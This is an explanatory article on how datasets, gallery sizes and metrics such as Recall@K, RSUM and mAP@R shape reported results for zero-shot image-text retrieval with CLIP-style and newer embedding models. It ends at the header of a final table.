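# Robustness of zero-shot image-text retrieval: how datasets and metrics shape the result

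## How image-text retrieval works and how it is tested

Image-text retrieval is the task of finding the image that fits a caption (text-to-image retrieval) or the caption that fits an image (image-to-text retrieval). The item someone searches with is the query, and the full set of candidates the system ranks for it is the gallery.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Most current systems descend from it. Before CLIP, teams that wanted good retrieval on a particular collection usually trained on examples from that collection. CLIP made it practical to skip that step, and researchers now compare models largely by how well they search collections they haven't been tuned on.

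### One caption, from text to ranked list

To encode the caption "a brown dog runs along a beach", CLIP's text encoder puts it in lower case, splits it into fragments from a vocabulary of 49,152, and passes these through a Transformer, a neural network in which each fragment's representation draws on the fragments before it. The network's output at the final position represents the whole sentence. A linear projection then turns that output into a vector, which has 512 numbers in one of the smaller CLIP models.

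Images go through a separate network, a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts each image into square patches, processes them together and projects the result into a vector of the same length as the text vector. In a name such as ViT-L/14, the letter indicates the size of the image network and the number is the patch width in pixels. A model like this is called a dual encoder because separate networks turn images and texts into vectors, which are compared only afterwards.

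The system compares a caption and an image by cosine similarity. It normalises each vector, dividing it by its length so that only its direction matters, and then takes the dot product of the two. Suppose the vectors had two numbers instead of 512, and the caption's were (3, 4). Its length is 5, so normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8). An image with the normalised vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and an image at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The system sorts the gallery by these scores and returns the highest-scoring images.

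Even a good model makes retrieval errors that follow a pattern. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) examined the text-to-image errors of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model on a standard test set and found that in 41% of them the model retrieved a "hub" image, one that comes up for many captions it does not match. A hub's vector happens to be close to the vectors of a great many texts.

### How training produces the shared space

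The two networks learn to place a dog photograph and a dog caption near each other only through contrastive training. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch has about 1.07 billion possible pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the rest.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Distribution-Aware Multimodal Dataset Distillation*, write out the usual loss. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between image i and text j, and let τ be a positive number called the temperature. The loss for image i is

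−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all texts in the batch. The fraction is the share of the total weight that falls on the image's own text, so the loss shrinks towards zero as that share approaches one. The same calculation runs from each text over all images, and the training loss averages the two.

The temperature sets how much a small gap in similarity counts. CLIP starts training with a temperature of 0.07. At that value, a right text that scores 0.30 gets about twice the weight of a wrong one that scores 0.25. CLIP adjusts the temperature as it trains, with a lower limit of 0.01. At that limit, the right text would get about 148 times the weight.

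SigLIP, a later family of dual encoders from Google, is trained with a sigmoid loss, which treats each image-text pairing separately as a match or a non-match instead of comparing it with the others in the batch. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues keep this loss and add training on captioning and on matching partial views of an image to the whole. Their training data came from a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion accompanying texts in 109 languages.

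### Cross-encoders and what they cost

A cross-encoder takes an image and a text together and returns a score for the pair. The network can relate individual words to regions of the image, so in principle it can check whether "brown" in a caption correctly describes the dog in the picture. A dual encoder has to compress the image into a single vector without access to the caption.

A cross-encoder needs far more computation than a dual encoder. With 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, a dual encoder needs 30,000 passes through its networks, after which each comparison is a single dot product. A cross-encoder needs a full pass for each of the 125 million pairings, and none of those results can be reused for a new query. Practical systems therefore use the cross-encoder only to reorder a short list. In *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), an embedding model with 2 billion parameters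 fetches the top 100 candidates and a reranker refines their order. With 100 candidates per caption, text-to-image retrieval in the example above takes 2.5 million cross-encoder passes instead of 125 million.

The rerankers in that work consistently improved on the embedding model that supplied the candidates, but *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found stable gains from reranking on only a limited subset of multimodal tasks. Joint processing also does little for retrieval if the model was trained for a different objective. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) tests models trained to generate captions, which score each image-text pair generatively. On the Flickr30k test set, the best of its own GenLIP models ranked the right image first for 72.5% of captions and a right caption first for 63.7% of images, compared with 85.3% and 95.9% for a SigLIP 2 dual encoder.

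### MS-COCO and Flickr30k

Most published comparisons use two datasets, MS-COCO (usually called COCO) and Flickr30k. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes with several interacting objects, and Flickr30k contains photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In both, people wrote five captions for each image. Researchers usually use the training, validation and test splits that Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei popularised. The Karpathy test split of COCO has 5,000 images and about 25,000 captions, and the Flickr30k test split has 1,000 images and 5,000 captions.

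The standard protocol, which *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) follows, computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption in the test split, then ranks the captions for each image and the images for each caption. In text-to-image retrieval on COCO, there are about 25,000 queries and a gallery of 5,000 images, with one labelled match per query. In image-to-text retrieval, there are 5,000 queries and a gallery of about 25,000 captions, with five labelled matches per query. Models nearly always score higher in image-to-text retrieval, partly because retrieving any of the five captions counts as correct.

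*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) scored the same models on Flickr30k with one selected caption per image and then with all five. Averaged over both directions, the share of queries with a correct top result rose from 74.35% to 81.88% for a small SigLIP model, and from 77.85% to 85.03% for a larger SigLIP 2 model. Comparing the small model's five-caption score with the larger model's one-caption score would therefore wrongly rank the small model higher.

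### Recall@K and RSUM, worked by hand

Recall@K is the share of queries with at least one labelled match among the first K results. For K = 5, *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) counts an image query as a success if any of its correct captions is in the top five, but a caption query only if its one correct image is.

For example, a made-up collection might have five images with two captions each, instead of five. A model would rank all five images for each of the ten captions, and all ten captions for each image.

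| Image | Rank of the image when caption A is the query | Rank of the image when caption B is the query | Ranks of captions A and B when the image is the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Red bus | 1 | 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Child with a kite | 1 | 3 | 2 and 7 |
| Bowl of soup | 1 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Sleeping cat | 2 | 1 | 9 and 6 |

In text-to-image retrieval, the right image ranks first for seven of the ten queries, so Recall@1 is 70%. Recall@5 and Recall@10 are both 100% because the gallery holds only five images, so the right one is always in the top five.

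Image-to-text retrieval has five queries, and only the higher-ranked of each image's two captions counts. The dog, the bus and the soup each have one of their captions in first place, so Recall@1 is 60%. The bus would score the same even if its other caption ranked last. The kite's higher-ranked caption is second, which raises Recall@5 to 80%. The cat's is sixth, so the cat succeeds only at K = 10, bringing Recall@10 to 100%.

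RSUM adds the six recall figures, here 70 + 100 + 100 + 60 + 80 + 100 = 510 out of a possible 600. It is convenient for ranking models by a single number, but it doesn't show which figures the points came from. Three of the six figures are 100 only because the gallery is tiny, an effect that persists in milder form at realistic sizes. Recall also depends on the labels. If the top result for the kite picture is a caption written for another image, it counts as an error even if it describes the kite picture well.

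### Zero-shot, distribution shift and robustness

Researchers usually call a retrieval result zero-shot if the model was not fine-tuned on the dataset used for testing. Radford and colleagues used the term for transfer to a new dataset without training specific to it. The model may still have seen similar or identical images or captions during pre-training. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, list public datasets among their training sources.

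Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or first tested on and the data it is later given. The new photographs may be darker, the captions may be longer, or the subject may be bird species instead of street scenes. Researchers either collect such data or simulate it with perturbations, which are deliberate changes such as blur in an image or typing errors in a caption.

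Robustness is how well performance holds up under a shift. Radford and colleagues made an early and influential claim that, in image classification, zero-shot CLIP was much more robust than supervised models with equal accuracy on ImageNet, the standard classification test. Retrieval can be tested in two directions and at several values of K, and there is more than one way to compute a drop in performance, so a claim about its robustness has to specify all three.

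There is a distribution shift even between COCO and Flickr30k, which look alike. Alomari and colleagues devised a small correction to a model's weights, computed from 25,000 labelled image-caption pairs in COCO's training data. Across 21 CLIP models, it raised RSUM by an average of 16.8 on the COCO test set and 6.6 on Flickr30k. The Flickr30k figure better indicates how the correction would perform on an unfamiliar collection, although Flickr30k's smaller test set also leaves less room to improve.

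### The leading models of 2025 and 2026

The top-scoring models follow one of two designs. The first is a scaled-up CLIP-style encoder, such as SigLIP 2 or Meta's Perception Encoder. The second starts from a multimodal language model, a chatbot-type network that already accepts images, and retrains it to output vectors. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that averages the network's outputs over the whole input and projects the average to 3,072 numbers. Zhou and colleagues at Tencent instead append a special marker to the input and use the network's final state at that marker. Models of this second type use one network for both images and texts, but they encode each separately and rank by cosine similarity, so they behave as dual encoders for retrieval.

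The table gives Recall@1 in per cent. CLIP's scores, as Tschannen and colleagues list them, are there as history.

| Model | COCO, text-to-image | COCO, image-to-text | Flickr30k, text-to-image | Flickr30k, image-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | 36.5 | 56.3 | 65.2 | 85.2 |
| SigLIP 2 g/16, 384 pixels (2025) | 56.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Perception Encoder core G (2025) | 58.1 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 96.2 |
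| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B (2026) | 58.7 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 90.7 |
| Voyage Multimodal 3.5 | 58.1 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 94.5 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (2026) | 62.9 | 78.8 | 89.1 | 97.4 |
| WeMM-Embedding 4B (2026) | 63.5 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| WeMM-Embedding 9B (2026) | 64.6 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 94.4 |

The Perception Encoder figures come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The Voyage figures come from Google's report on its own competing model, and Zhou and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-Embedding themselves.

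The table omits MetaCLIP 2, another Meta model, because Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) concentrate on multilingual retrieval. On XM3600, a test in 36 languages, their largest model reaches a Recall@1 of 51.5% for text-to-image and 64.3% for image-to-text retrieval. *MetaCLIP 2* also reports 59.7% for image-to-text retrieval with a SigLIP 2 model. Tschannen and colleagues report 57.5% for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size and resolution, and this difference of about two points is as large as many of the gaps between models.

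Some discrepancies are larger. Tschannen and colleagues list a text-to-image score of 63.1% on COCO for the largest DFN model, which would place it near the top of the table. Bolya and colleagues list 55.6% for a DFN model of the same size at a higher resolution, and 71.8% for image-to-text. The mean of those two scores is 63.7%, so the 63.1% is quite possibly an average of both directions mislabeled as a text-to-image score. Tschannen and colleagues also note that the network that selected DFN's training data had itself been fine-tuned on COCO and Flickr, so DFN's results on these datasets are not strictly zero-shot.

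Training captions also affect retrieval results. Bolya and colleagues compared their largest encoder before and after a short further round of training that included 22 million videos with detailed synthetic captions. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 85.2% to 85.4%, but text-to-image Recall@1 on COCO rose from 53.1% to 58.1%. They attribute the gain to the detail and accuracy of the new captions. Part of it may also arise because the new captions, like COCO's and unlike much web text, describe what is visible.

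Every newer model in the table beats CLIP, from 2021, in every column, and by wide margins on COCO. The order of the newer models depends on the column, and each of the four columns has a different leader. In text-to-image retrieval, Voyage's model is slightly ahead of Gemini Embedding 2 on Flickr30k but almost five points behind it on COCO. The larger WeMM model beats the smaller one in both text-to-image columns and loses in both image-to-text columns. The order changes even on clean photographs with ordinary captions, without blurred images or misspelt words. When a paper calls one model more robust than another, the result may therefore partly reflect the test it used.

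## Recall@K and the size of the gallery

Recall@K depends on how many other items are ranked alongside the labelled match and how closely they resemble it. It also depends on K, the queries in the test set, and the rule for counting a success when a query has several labelled matches.

### What a random ranking scores

The chance level is the recall that a random ranking would reach. For a caption with one labelled image in a gallery of N images, it is K/N. With 1,000 images, that gives 0.1% for Recall@1, 0.5% for Recall@5 and 1% for Recall@10. With 5,000 images, the levels are 0.02%, 0.1% and 0.2%.

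Chance levels for image-to-text retrieval are almost identical to those for text-to-image retrieval, because each image has five labelled captions but the gallery also holds five times as many items.

Levels this low hardly affect a score of 50% or 90%. Gallery size affects scores far more through near misses, where a model ranks one or two wrong items just above the right one.

### The same pictures in a larger gallery

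*ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a paper mainly about missing labels in COCO, scores 25 models in the two usual ways. For "COCO 5K", each model searches all 5,000 test images or all their captions. For "COCO 1K", it searches five folds of 1,000 images and their captions separately, and its scores are averaged. The table gives Recall@1 in per cent, averaged over both directions.

| Model | Galleries of 1,000 images | Gallery of 5,000 images | Relative drop |
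|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, fine-tuned on COCO | 86.12 | 73.11 | 15% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 64.83 | 46.44 | 28% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 59.47 | 40.28 | 32% |
| PCME, trained on COCO | 61.72 | 38.03 | 38% |

CLIP ViT-L/14's score falls by 28% and BLIP's by 15%, though no image or caption has changed. A 28% drop between clean and blurred photographs would look like a serious lack of robustness.

The loss comes from near misses, many of which become successes in the smaller galleries. Suppose the right image ranks r-th among all 5,000. It ranks first in its own fold only if none of the r − 1 images above it is in that fold. Each has about a one-in-five chance of being there, so the right image comes first with a probability of about 0.8 to the power r − 1. That is 80% for an image ranked second, 41% for one ranked fifth and 13% for one ranked tenth. A model with more near misses therefore gains more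 from the smaller galleries.

Gallery size can change the order of models. PCME, an older model that learned to match images and texts from COCO alone, leads CLIP ViT-B/32 by 2.25 points in the small galleries but trails it by 2.25 points in the large one. Such swaps are fairly rare. Chun and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation between Recall@1 on COCO 1K and on COCO 5K is 0.89, so about 17 of the 300 pairs change order.

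Recall@5 on COCO 5K agrees even more closely with Recall@1 on COCO 1K, at 0.97, probably because the top five of 5,000 and the top one of 1,000 are both the top 0.1% of the gallery.

Gallery size also accounts for much of why COCO looks harder than Flickr30k. The Recall@1 scores listed earlier for CLIP ViT-L/14, averaged over both directions, are 46.4% on COCO and 75.2% on Flickr30k, a gap of almost 29 points. But the standard COCO gallery is five times as large as Flickr30k's. On COCO 1K, which matches Flickr30k's gallery size, the model scores 64.8%, and the gap shrinks to about 10 points. Differences in the pictures, captions and labels can explain at most those 10 points.

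Real collections are often much larger than either test gallery. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP, on the usual test images and then on whole datasets. For the smallest model tested, text-to-image Recall@1 fell from 67.2% with 1,000 images to 30.5% with all 31,000 on Flickr30k, and from 38.8% to 13.0% on COCO. This comparison isolates the effect of gallery size less well than the one between COCO folds, because the queries change along with the gallery. A bigger collection also contains more unlabelled matches. Even so, a score on 1,000 images is a poor guide to how often a search of 31,000 will succeed.

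Some papers use smaller galleries than the standard ones. *ZOMP* (Ghiasvand, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes every Flickr30k image that also appears in the older Flickr8k, leaving 761 of the 1,000 test images. An image that ranked second in the full gallery then has about a 24% chance of moving up to first, because the image above it may have been removed. The paper states the change openly, but its Flickr30k scores shouldn't go in a table beside standard ones.

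### Larger K and the ceiling

Raising K makes the task easier for every model. Once scores approach 100%, better models can score only slightly higher than weaker ones. Lin and colleagues' text-to-image results on Flickr30k, in per cent, show this effect for their smallest and largest OpenCLIP models.

| Gallery | K | ViT-B | ViT-H | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test images | 1 | 67.20 | 76.10 | 8.90 |
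| 1,000 test images | 5 | 88.68 | 93.44 | 4.76 |
| 1,000 test images | 10 | 93.06 | 96.42 | 3.36 |
| All 31,000 images | 1 | 30.54 | 41.18 | 10.64 |
| All 31,000 images | 5 | 52.17 | 64.03 | 11.86 |
| All 31,000 images | 10 | 61.27 | 72.61 | 11.34 |

With only the test images in the gallery, the gap between the two models at K = 10 is less than half the gap at K = 1. With the whole dataset in the gallery, the gap doesn't shrink, because both models' recall is still far from 100% at K = 10. A large K is therefore a poor choice for comparing strong models on a small gallery, but reasonable on a large one.

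The same compression affects RSUM. The two models' RSUMs differ by 21.0 points on the test images: 17.0 from text-to-image retrieval and 4.0 from image-to-text retrieval, where even the smaller model reaches 97.9% at K = 5.

A small gallery can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Lin and colleagues propose a method that suppresses selected parts of the image network. On the test images, one version adds 3.1 points to the smallest model's text-to-image Recall@1 but only 1.4 to its Recall@10, which they attribute to saturation. On all 31,000 images, the same version adds 2.1 points to Recall@1 and 2.8 to Recall@10.

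### Galleries of hard negatives

A small gallery can still be difficult if it contains hard negatives, which are wrong items that closely resemble the right one. Dutta and Kanungo (2026) used hard negatives in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* because they regard full-gallery retrieval on Flickr30k as largely saturated among the leading models.

They sampled 5,000 Flickr30k images and took one caption for each. A text encoder unrelated to the systems being tested then compared all the captions. For each query, the gallery consisted of the correct image and the 24 images whose captions were most similar to the query. They drew 1,000 queries at random and tested two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Amazon's Nova 2. They also tested two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received all 25 images in one prompt, in random order,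 and returned a ranking.

| System | Recall@1 | 95% interval | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 80.4% | 78.0 to 82.9 | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 77.2 to 82.3 | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9% | 76.3 to 81.6 | 91.5% |
| Amazon Nova 2 | 67.3% | 64.4 to 70.3 | 84.4% |

With 25 images per gallery, a random ranking would score 4% at K = 1 and 12% at K = 3. Yet Gemini Embedding 2 does worse here than on the standard test with 1,000 images, where Google reports a text-to-image Recall@1 of 89.1%. The 24 selected distractors seem to lower the score more than 999 unselected ones. The comparison is rough, because the queries come from a different sample of Flickr30k and the study has no random galleries for reference. Random galleries of 25 would be very easy, though, since an image that ranks tenth among 1,000 would come first in about 80% of them.

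Dutta and Kanungo assert that full-gallery retrieval is saturated but don't measure this. The claim fits image-to-text retrieval, where the best Recall@1 in the earlier table is 97.4%. It is less convincing for text-to-image retrieval, the direction they study, where the best model fails to rank the right image first for about one caption in ten. The claim also holds only for the small test gallery. When the gallery contains all 31,000 images, even the largest OpenCLIP model ranks the right one first for 41% of captions.

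A hard negative, an image whose caption is very similar to the query, may fit the query as well as the labelled image does. Dutta and Kanungo acknowledge this and show a query for which every system returned a reasonable picture, but only Gemini Embedding 2's counted as correct. Some of the 20% of queries that the best system missed are therefore probably not real errors. Nova 2 may have scored low because Dutta and Kanungo ran it in a general indexing mode instead of the image-retrieval mode that Amazon also offers.

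This design limits the size of the gallery because every candidate has to fit in the language model's prompt. GPT-4.1 took 6,100 seconds to rank the 1,000 galleries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 9,415. The embedding models took about a second each once their vectors were ready. Dutta and Kanungo warn that the order of the systems may not be the same for large galleries.

### Two definitions of recall for image queries

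Ghiasvand and colleagues score image-to-text retrieval by the usual any-match rule, which counts a query as successful if at least one of the image's captions is in the top K results. In document search, recall more often means the fraction of all relevant items that the system finds.

Suppose an image's five captions rank 2nd, 3rd, 8th, 40th and 200th. Under the any-match rule, the query scores 0% at K = 1 and 100% at K = 5 and K = 10. If the score is instead the fraction of the five captions found, it is 0%, 40% and 60%. That fraction cannot exceed 20% at K = 1, because the top result can be only one of the five captions, so a perfect model would have an RSUM of 520 instead of 600. The two definitions give the same scores for text-to-image retrieval on COCO and Flickr30k, where each caption has a single labelled image.

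Lin and colleagues' results for Chinese-CLIP, trained on about 200 million Chinese image-text pairs, suggest how much the any-match rule can raise image-to-text scores. On a Chinese translation of Flickr30k, the smallest model they test has a Recall@1 of 73.7% for image-to-text retrieval and 62.1% for text-to-image. On COCO-CN, which averages fewer than 1.4 captions per image, image-to-text is the lower of the two, at 56.2% compared with 62.2%. Having fewer captions per image should lower image-to-text scores relative to text-to-image scores, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

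Under either definition, recall can't fall as K grows, because the first ten results include the first five. Readers can use this to check published tables. In *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval*, Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the dual encoder GroupViT on Flickr30k-FG, a version of Flickr30k with more detailed captions. They report image-to-text recall of 53.88% at K = 5 and 52.30% at K = 10. These figures can't both be correct for the same rankings, and both are included in the model's image-to-text sum of 144.68.

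With 1,000 test images, an any-match score counts whole images, so its percentage needs only one decimal place. All eight image-to-text Recall@10 scores that Hendriksen and colleagues give for Flickr30k and Flickr30k-FG fit this pattern. The eight Recall@5 scores all need two decimal places and are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if the count were out of 5,000. The two columns were probably counted differently, which would make comparisons between them unsafe for every model in the table.

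### Names for the two directions

Abbreviations can make readers confuse the two retrieval directions. Shen and colleagues write "TR" for image-to-text retrieval and "IR" for text-to-image retrieval, after the kind of item the system returns. A reader who takes "TR" to mean retrieval with a text query would assign every result to the wrong direction. Mistakes also happen with seemingly safer labels such as "I2T". In a footnote, Chun and colleagues attribute one original match per query to "I2T", although in COCO each caption query has one original match and each image query has five.

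If a paper doesn't define its labels, readers can often infer the retrieval direction from the scores, since image-to-text retrieval usually scores higher. Shen and colleagues' reference model, trained on all the Flickr30k training data, reaches 61.5% for TR@1 and 47.8% for IR@1. This inference is less reliable on unusual collections. On RSICD, a dataset of remote-sensing images, one of the adapted CLIP models that Ghiasvand and colleagues test scores 4.2% for image-to-text and 5.1% for text-to-image retrieval.

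### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Even with a fixed gallery and a fixed definition of Recall@K, a different sample of queries would give a somewhat different score. If a fraction p of n independent queries succeeds, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a Recall@1 of 90% on 1,000 queries, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 88.1% to 91.9%.

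Flickr30k's 5,000 test captions are not independent, because the five captions of each image have the same target. If that image is dark or has a near twin in the gallery, all five are likely to fail together. The formula assumes independence and gives a standard error of 0.42 points for n = 5,000. If the five captions always succeeded or failed together, 5,000 captions would carry no more information than 1,000, and the standard error would be 0.95 points again.

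The actual standard error lies between these two values. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two captions of the same image, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4ρ. Assuming a ρ of 0.3, which is plausible but not measured, the standard error is 0.63 points, about 50% larger than if the captions were independent.

A comparison of two models can be more precise than either score alone, because both models answer the same queries. In Dutta and Kanungo's test, Gemini Embedding 2 and GPT-4.1 both succeeded on 716 queries and both failed on 123, so those queries don't favor either model. Of the other 161, Gemini Embedding 2 alone succeeded on 88 and GPT-4.1 alone on 73. By McNemar's test, if each of these 161 queries were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time.

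This doesn't mean the two systems are equal. Based on the counts, Gemini Embedding 2 leads by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +4. The standard error of the lead is 1.3 points, but would be 1.8 if the two scores were treated as independent.

Readers can rarely run such a test from published recall figures alone. In the earlier table, Gemini Embedding 2 has an image-to-text Recall@1 of 97.4% on Flickr30k and WeMM-Embedding 4B has 96.6%, or 26 and 34 failures. If the 34 include all of the 26, the models differ on eight queries and Gemini succeeds on all eight, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, the models differ on 60 queries, of which Gemini succeeds on 34 and WeMM on 26, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Without the results for each query, a reader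 can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

When each image has several captions, a paired bootstrap over images handles both problems. For a test set of 1,000 images, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the captions of each drawn image, along with both models' recorded successes and failures.
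3. Compute recall for each model on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Ghiasvand and colleagues use 5,000 repetitions to compare ways of adapting CLIP with a small amount of training. Because their models are not zero-shot, they resample each method's three training runs as well as the images. A comparison of fixed zero-shot models only needs to resample the images. With the larger of their two training sets, their method leads a rival, BPT-VLM, by 2.60 points on COCO, with an interval from 2.11 to 3.09. On Flickr8k, it leads by 3.36 points, with an interval from 2.02 to 4.72. The Flickr8k interval is nearly three times as wide as the COCO one, largely because the Flickr8k test set has 1,000 images and COCO's has 5,000. On RSICD, with the smaller training set, their method leads another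 rival by 1.03 points, and the interval includes zero.

Bootstrapping the recorded result for each query measures only the uncertainty from the choice of queries. Those results all come from ranking the original gallery, so even with a narrow confidence interval on COCO 1K, the model that leads there may not lead on COCO 5K.

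## Correct matches that the benchmarks do not label

COCO's annotators described one photograph at a time, without considering the rest of the collection. A caption such as "A man on a court swinging a tennis racket" therefore fits many of COCO's tennis pictures, but the labels link it to only one. If a model ranks one of the others first, it has found an unlabelled match, which is correct but which Recall@1 counts as an error. The same happens in image-to-text retrieval when a model returns a fitting caption that was written for a similar image.

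### How ECCV Caption found the missing matches

Chun and colleagues built ECCV Caption (Extended COCO Validation Caption) to find correct matches that the COCO test set does not label. The set has 125 million possible pairs, too many for people to check, so they sampled 1,333 captions and 1,261 images as queries and used five models to find candidate matches. PVSE, VSRN and PCME had learned to match images and texts from COCO alone, while ViLT and CLIP ViT-B/32 had been trained on much larger collections.

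Each model proposed its top five results for every query, which gave 46,424 different pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged pairs in batches of 20. Every batch included one original COCO match and one random pair to detect careless work. The workers rated each pair "100% yes", "partially yes", "mostly no" or "100% no". They judged 43,200 pairs, including the checks, and rated 21,995 of them "100% yes" or "partially yes". Chun and colleagues removed unusable captions, such as "I am unable to see an image above", and added the matches from an earlier relabelling project, CrissCrossed Captions.

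The caption queries now have 11,279 matching images, an average of 8.5 per caption instead of the one in COCO. The image queries have 22,550 matching captions, an average of 17.9 per image instead of five.

Two earlier attempts to find unlabeled matches used different methods. CrissCrossed Captions was built mainly by looking for captions that resemble other captions and having people rate the resulting pairs. *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations* (2022) counts 10,614 matches from it beyond COCO's 25,000. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2021), the paper that introduced PCME, uses Plausible Match, which needs no human judges and relies on the 80 object classes that COCO marks in its images. A caption matches an image if the image's classes differ from those of the caption's original image by no more than a chosen number.

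The percentages in the table compare the three sets of labels with the workers' verdicts. Precision is the share of a set's matches that the workers accepted, and recall is the share of the accepted matches that the set contains. The figures for Plausible Match use its strictest form, which allows no differences.

| Labels | Text-to-image precision | Text-to-image recall | Image-to-text precision | Image-to-text recall |
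|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 96.4 | 13.8 | 96.9 | 21.1 |
| CrissCrossed Captions | 93.2 | 16.1 | 95.5 | 23.0 |
| Plausible Match | 56.6 | 61.8 | 65.3 | 56.5 |

Nearly all of the matches labeled in COCO are correct, but they are only a small share of the correct matches between its images and captions. CrissCrossed Captions covers only slightly more. Plausible Match finds most of the missing matches but also many false ones, because it does not distinguish, for example, a racket in someone's hand from a racket on the ground.

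The recall figures are inflated because they count only matches that the five models found, but the workers' generous standard has the opposite effect. Workers gave a full yes to 36.0% of the results in CLIP's top-five lists and a partial yes to 38.0%. In one of the paper's examples, "A gray horse grazing in a field on a sunny day" got a partial yes for a picture of two horses, one of them white.

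The verified matches can't all be equally good. If they were, a perfect model would be choosing among them at random and would rank the labelled image first for only about 14% of captions, but the best text-to-image Recall@1 in the earlier table of leading models is 64.6%. Either the labelled image usually fits its caption better than the other matches do, or the models learned patterns in COCO's captions during training, and probably both are true.

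### R-Precision and mAP@R

With several matches per query, a metric can reward a model for finding more than one of them. Let R be the number of labelled matches for a query, and let m(i) be 1 if the result at rank i is a match and 0 if it isn't. R-Precision is the share of matches among the first R results:

R-Precision = (1/R) Σᵢ₌₁ᴿ m(i)

R-Precision ignores the order within those R results. To take it into account, let P(i) = (m(1) + … + m(i)) / i, the share of matches among the first i results. The score for one query is then

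AP@R = (1/R) Σᵢ₌₁ᴿ m(i) · P(i)

and mAP@R is its mean over all queries. Ordinary average precision, which *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) defines in the same way, also gives credit for matches further down the ranking. mAP@R stops at rank R.

Suppose a caption has eight matching images, and a model ranks a wrong image first and seven of the matches in the next seven places. Recall@1 is zero, while R-Precision is 7/8, or 87.5%. For AP@R, the matches at ranks 2 to 8 contribute 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7 and 7/8, which add up to 5.28. Dividing by eight gives 66.0%.

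Chun and colleagues used this ranking and four others to test which metric agrees with people's preferences. They took 40 captions with five to eight matching images, built the five rankings for each caption, and showed people two rankings at a time. Eight people judged each pair, which gave 3,200 choices. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices to give each ranking a score, where the chance that people prefer ranking i to ranking j is the score of i divided by the sum of both scores. The table gives the metrics in per cent for a caption with eight matches.

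| Ranking | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | R-Precision | AP@R | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the first result is wrong | 0 | 100 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 70.85 |
| B: only the first result is right | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.15 |
| C: the first five are wrong, the rest right | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 10.3 | 10.66 |
| D: only the fifth result is right | 0 | 100 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.89 |
| E: all results are wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

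AP@R puts the five rankings in the same order as the preference scores. Recall@1 scores B higher than A, and R-Precision scores C higher than B.

The published counts behind these scores don't match them, however. As printed, people preferred C to A by 254 to 66. Swapping label A with C and B with D in that table would give exactly the reported order, so the labels were probably mixed up. Either way, people preferred A to B, by 231 to 89 as printed or 273 to 23 after the swap, and this is the comparison on which Recall@1 fails. The study supports mAP@R over Recall@1 for people who want several good results. B is still better for someone who needs only one picture and takes the first one offered.

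### A different order for the same 25 models

Many models change rank under the new labels and metric. Kendall's rank correlation between Recall@1 on COCO 1K and mAP@R on ECCV Caption is only 0.47, so about 80 of the 300 pairs of models change order. Between Recall@1 on COCO 1K and Recall@1 on COCO 5K, the correlation is 0.89, and about 17 pairs change order. The table gives scores for six of the models in per cent, averaged over both retrieval directions.

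| Model | COCO 5K Recall@1 | ECCV Recall@1 | ECCV mAP@R |
|---|---|---|---|
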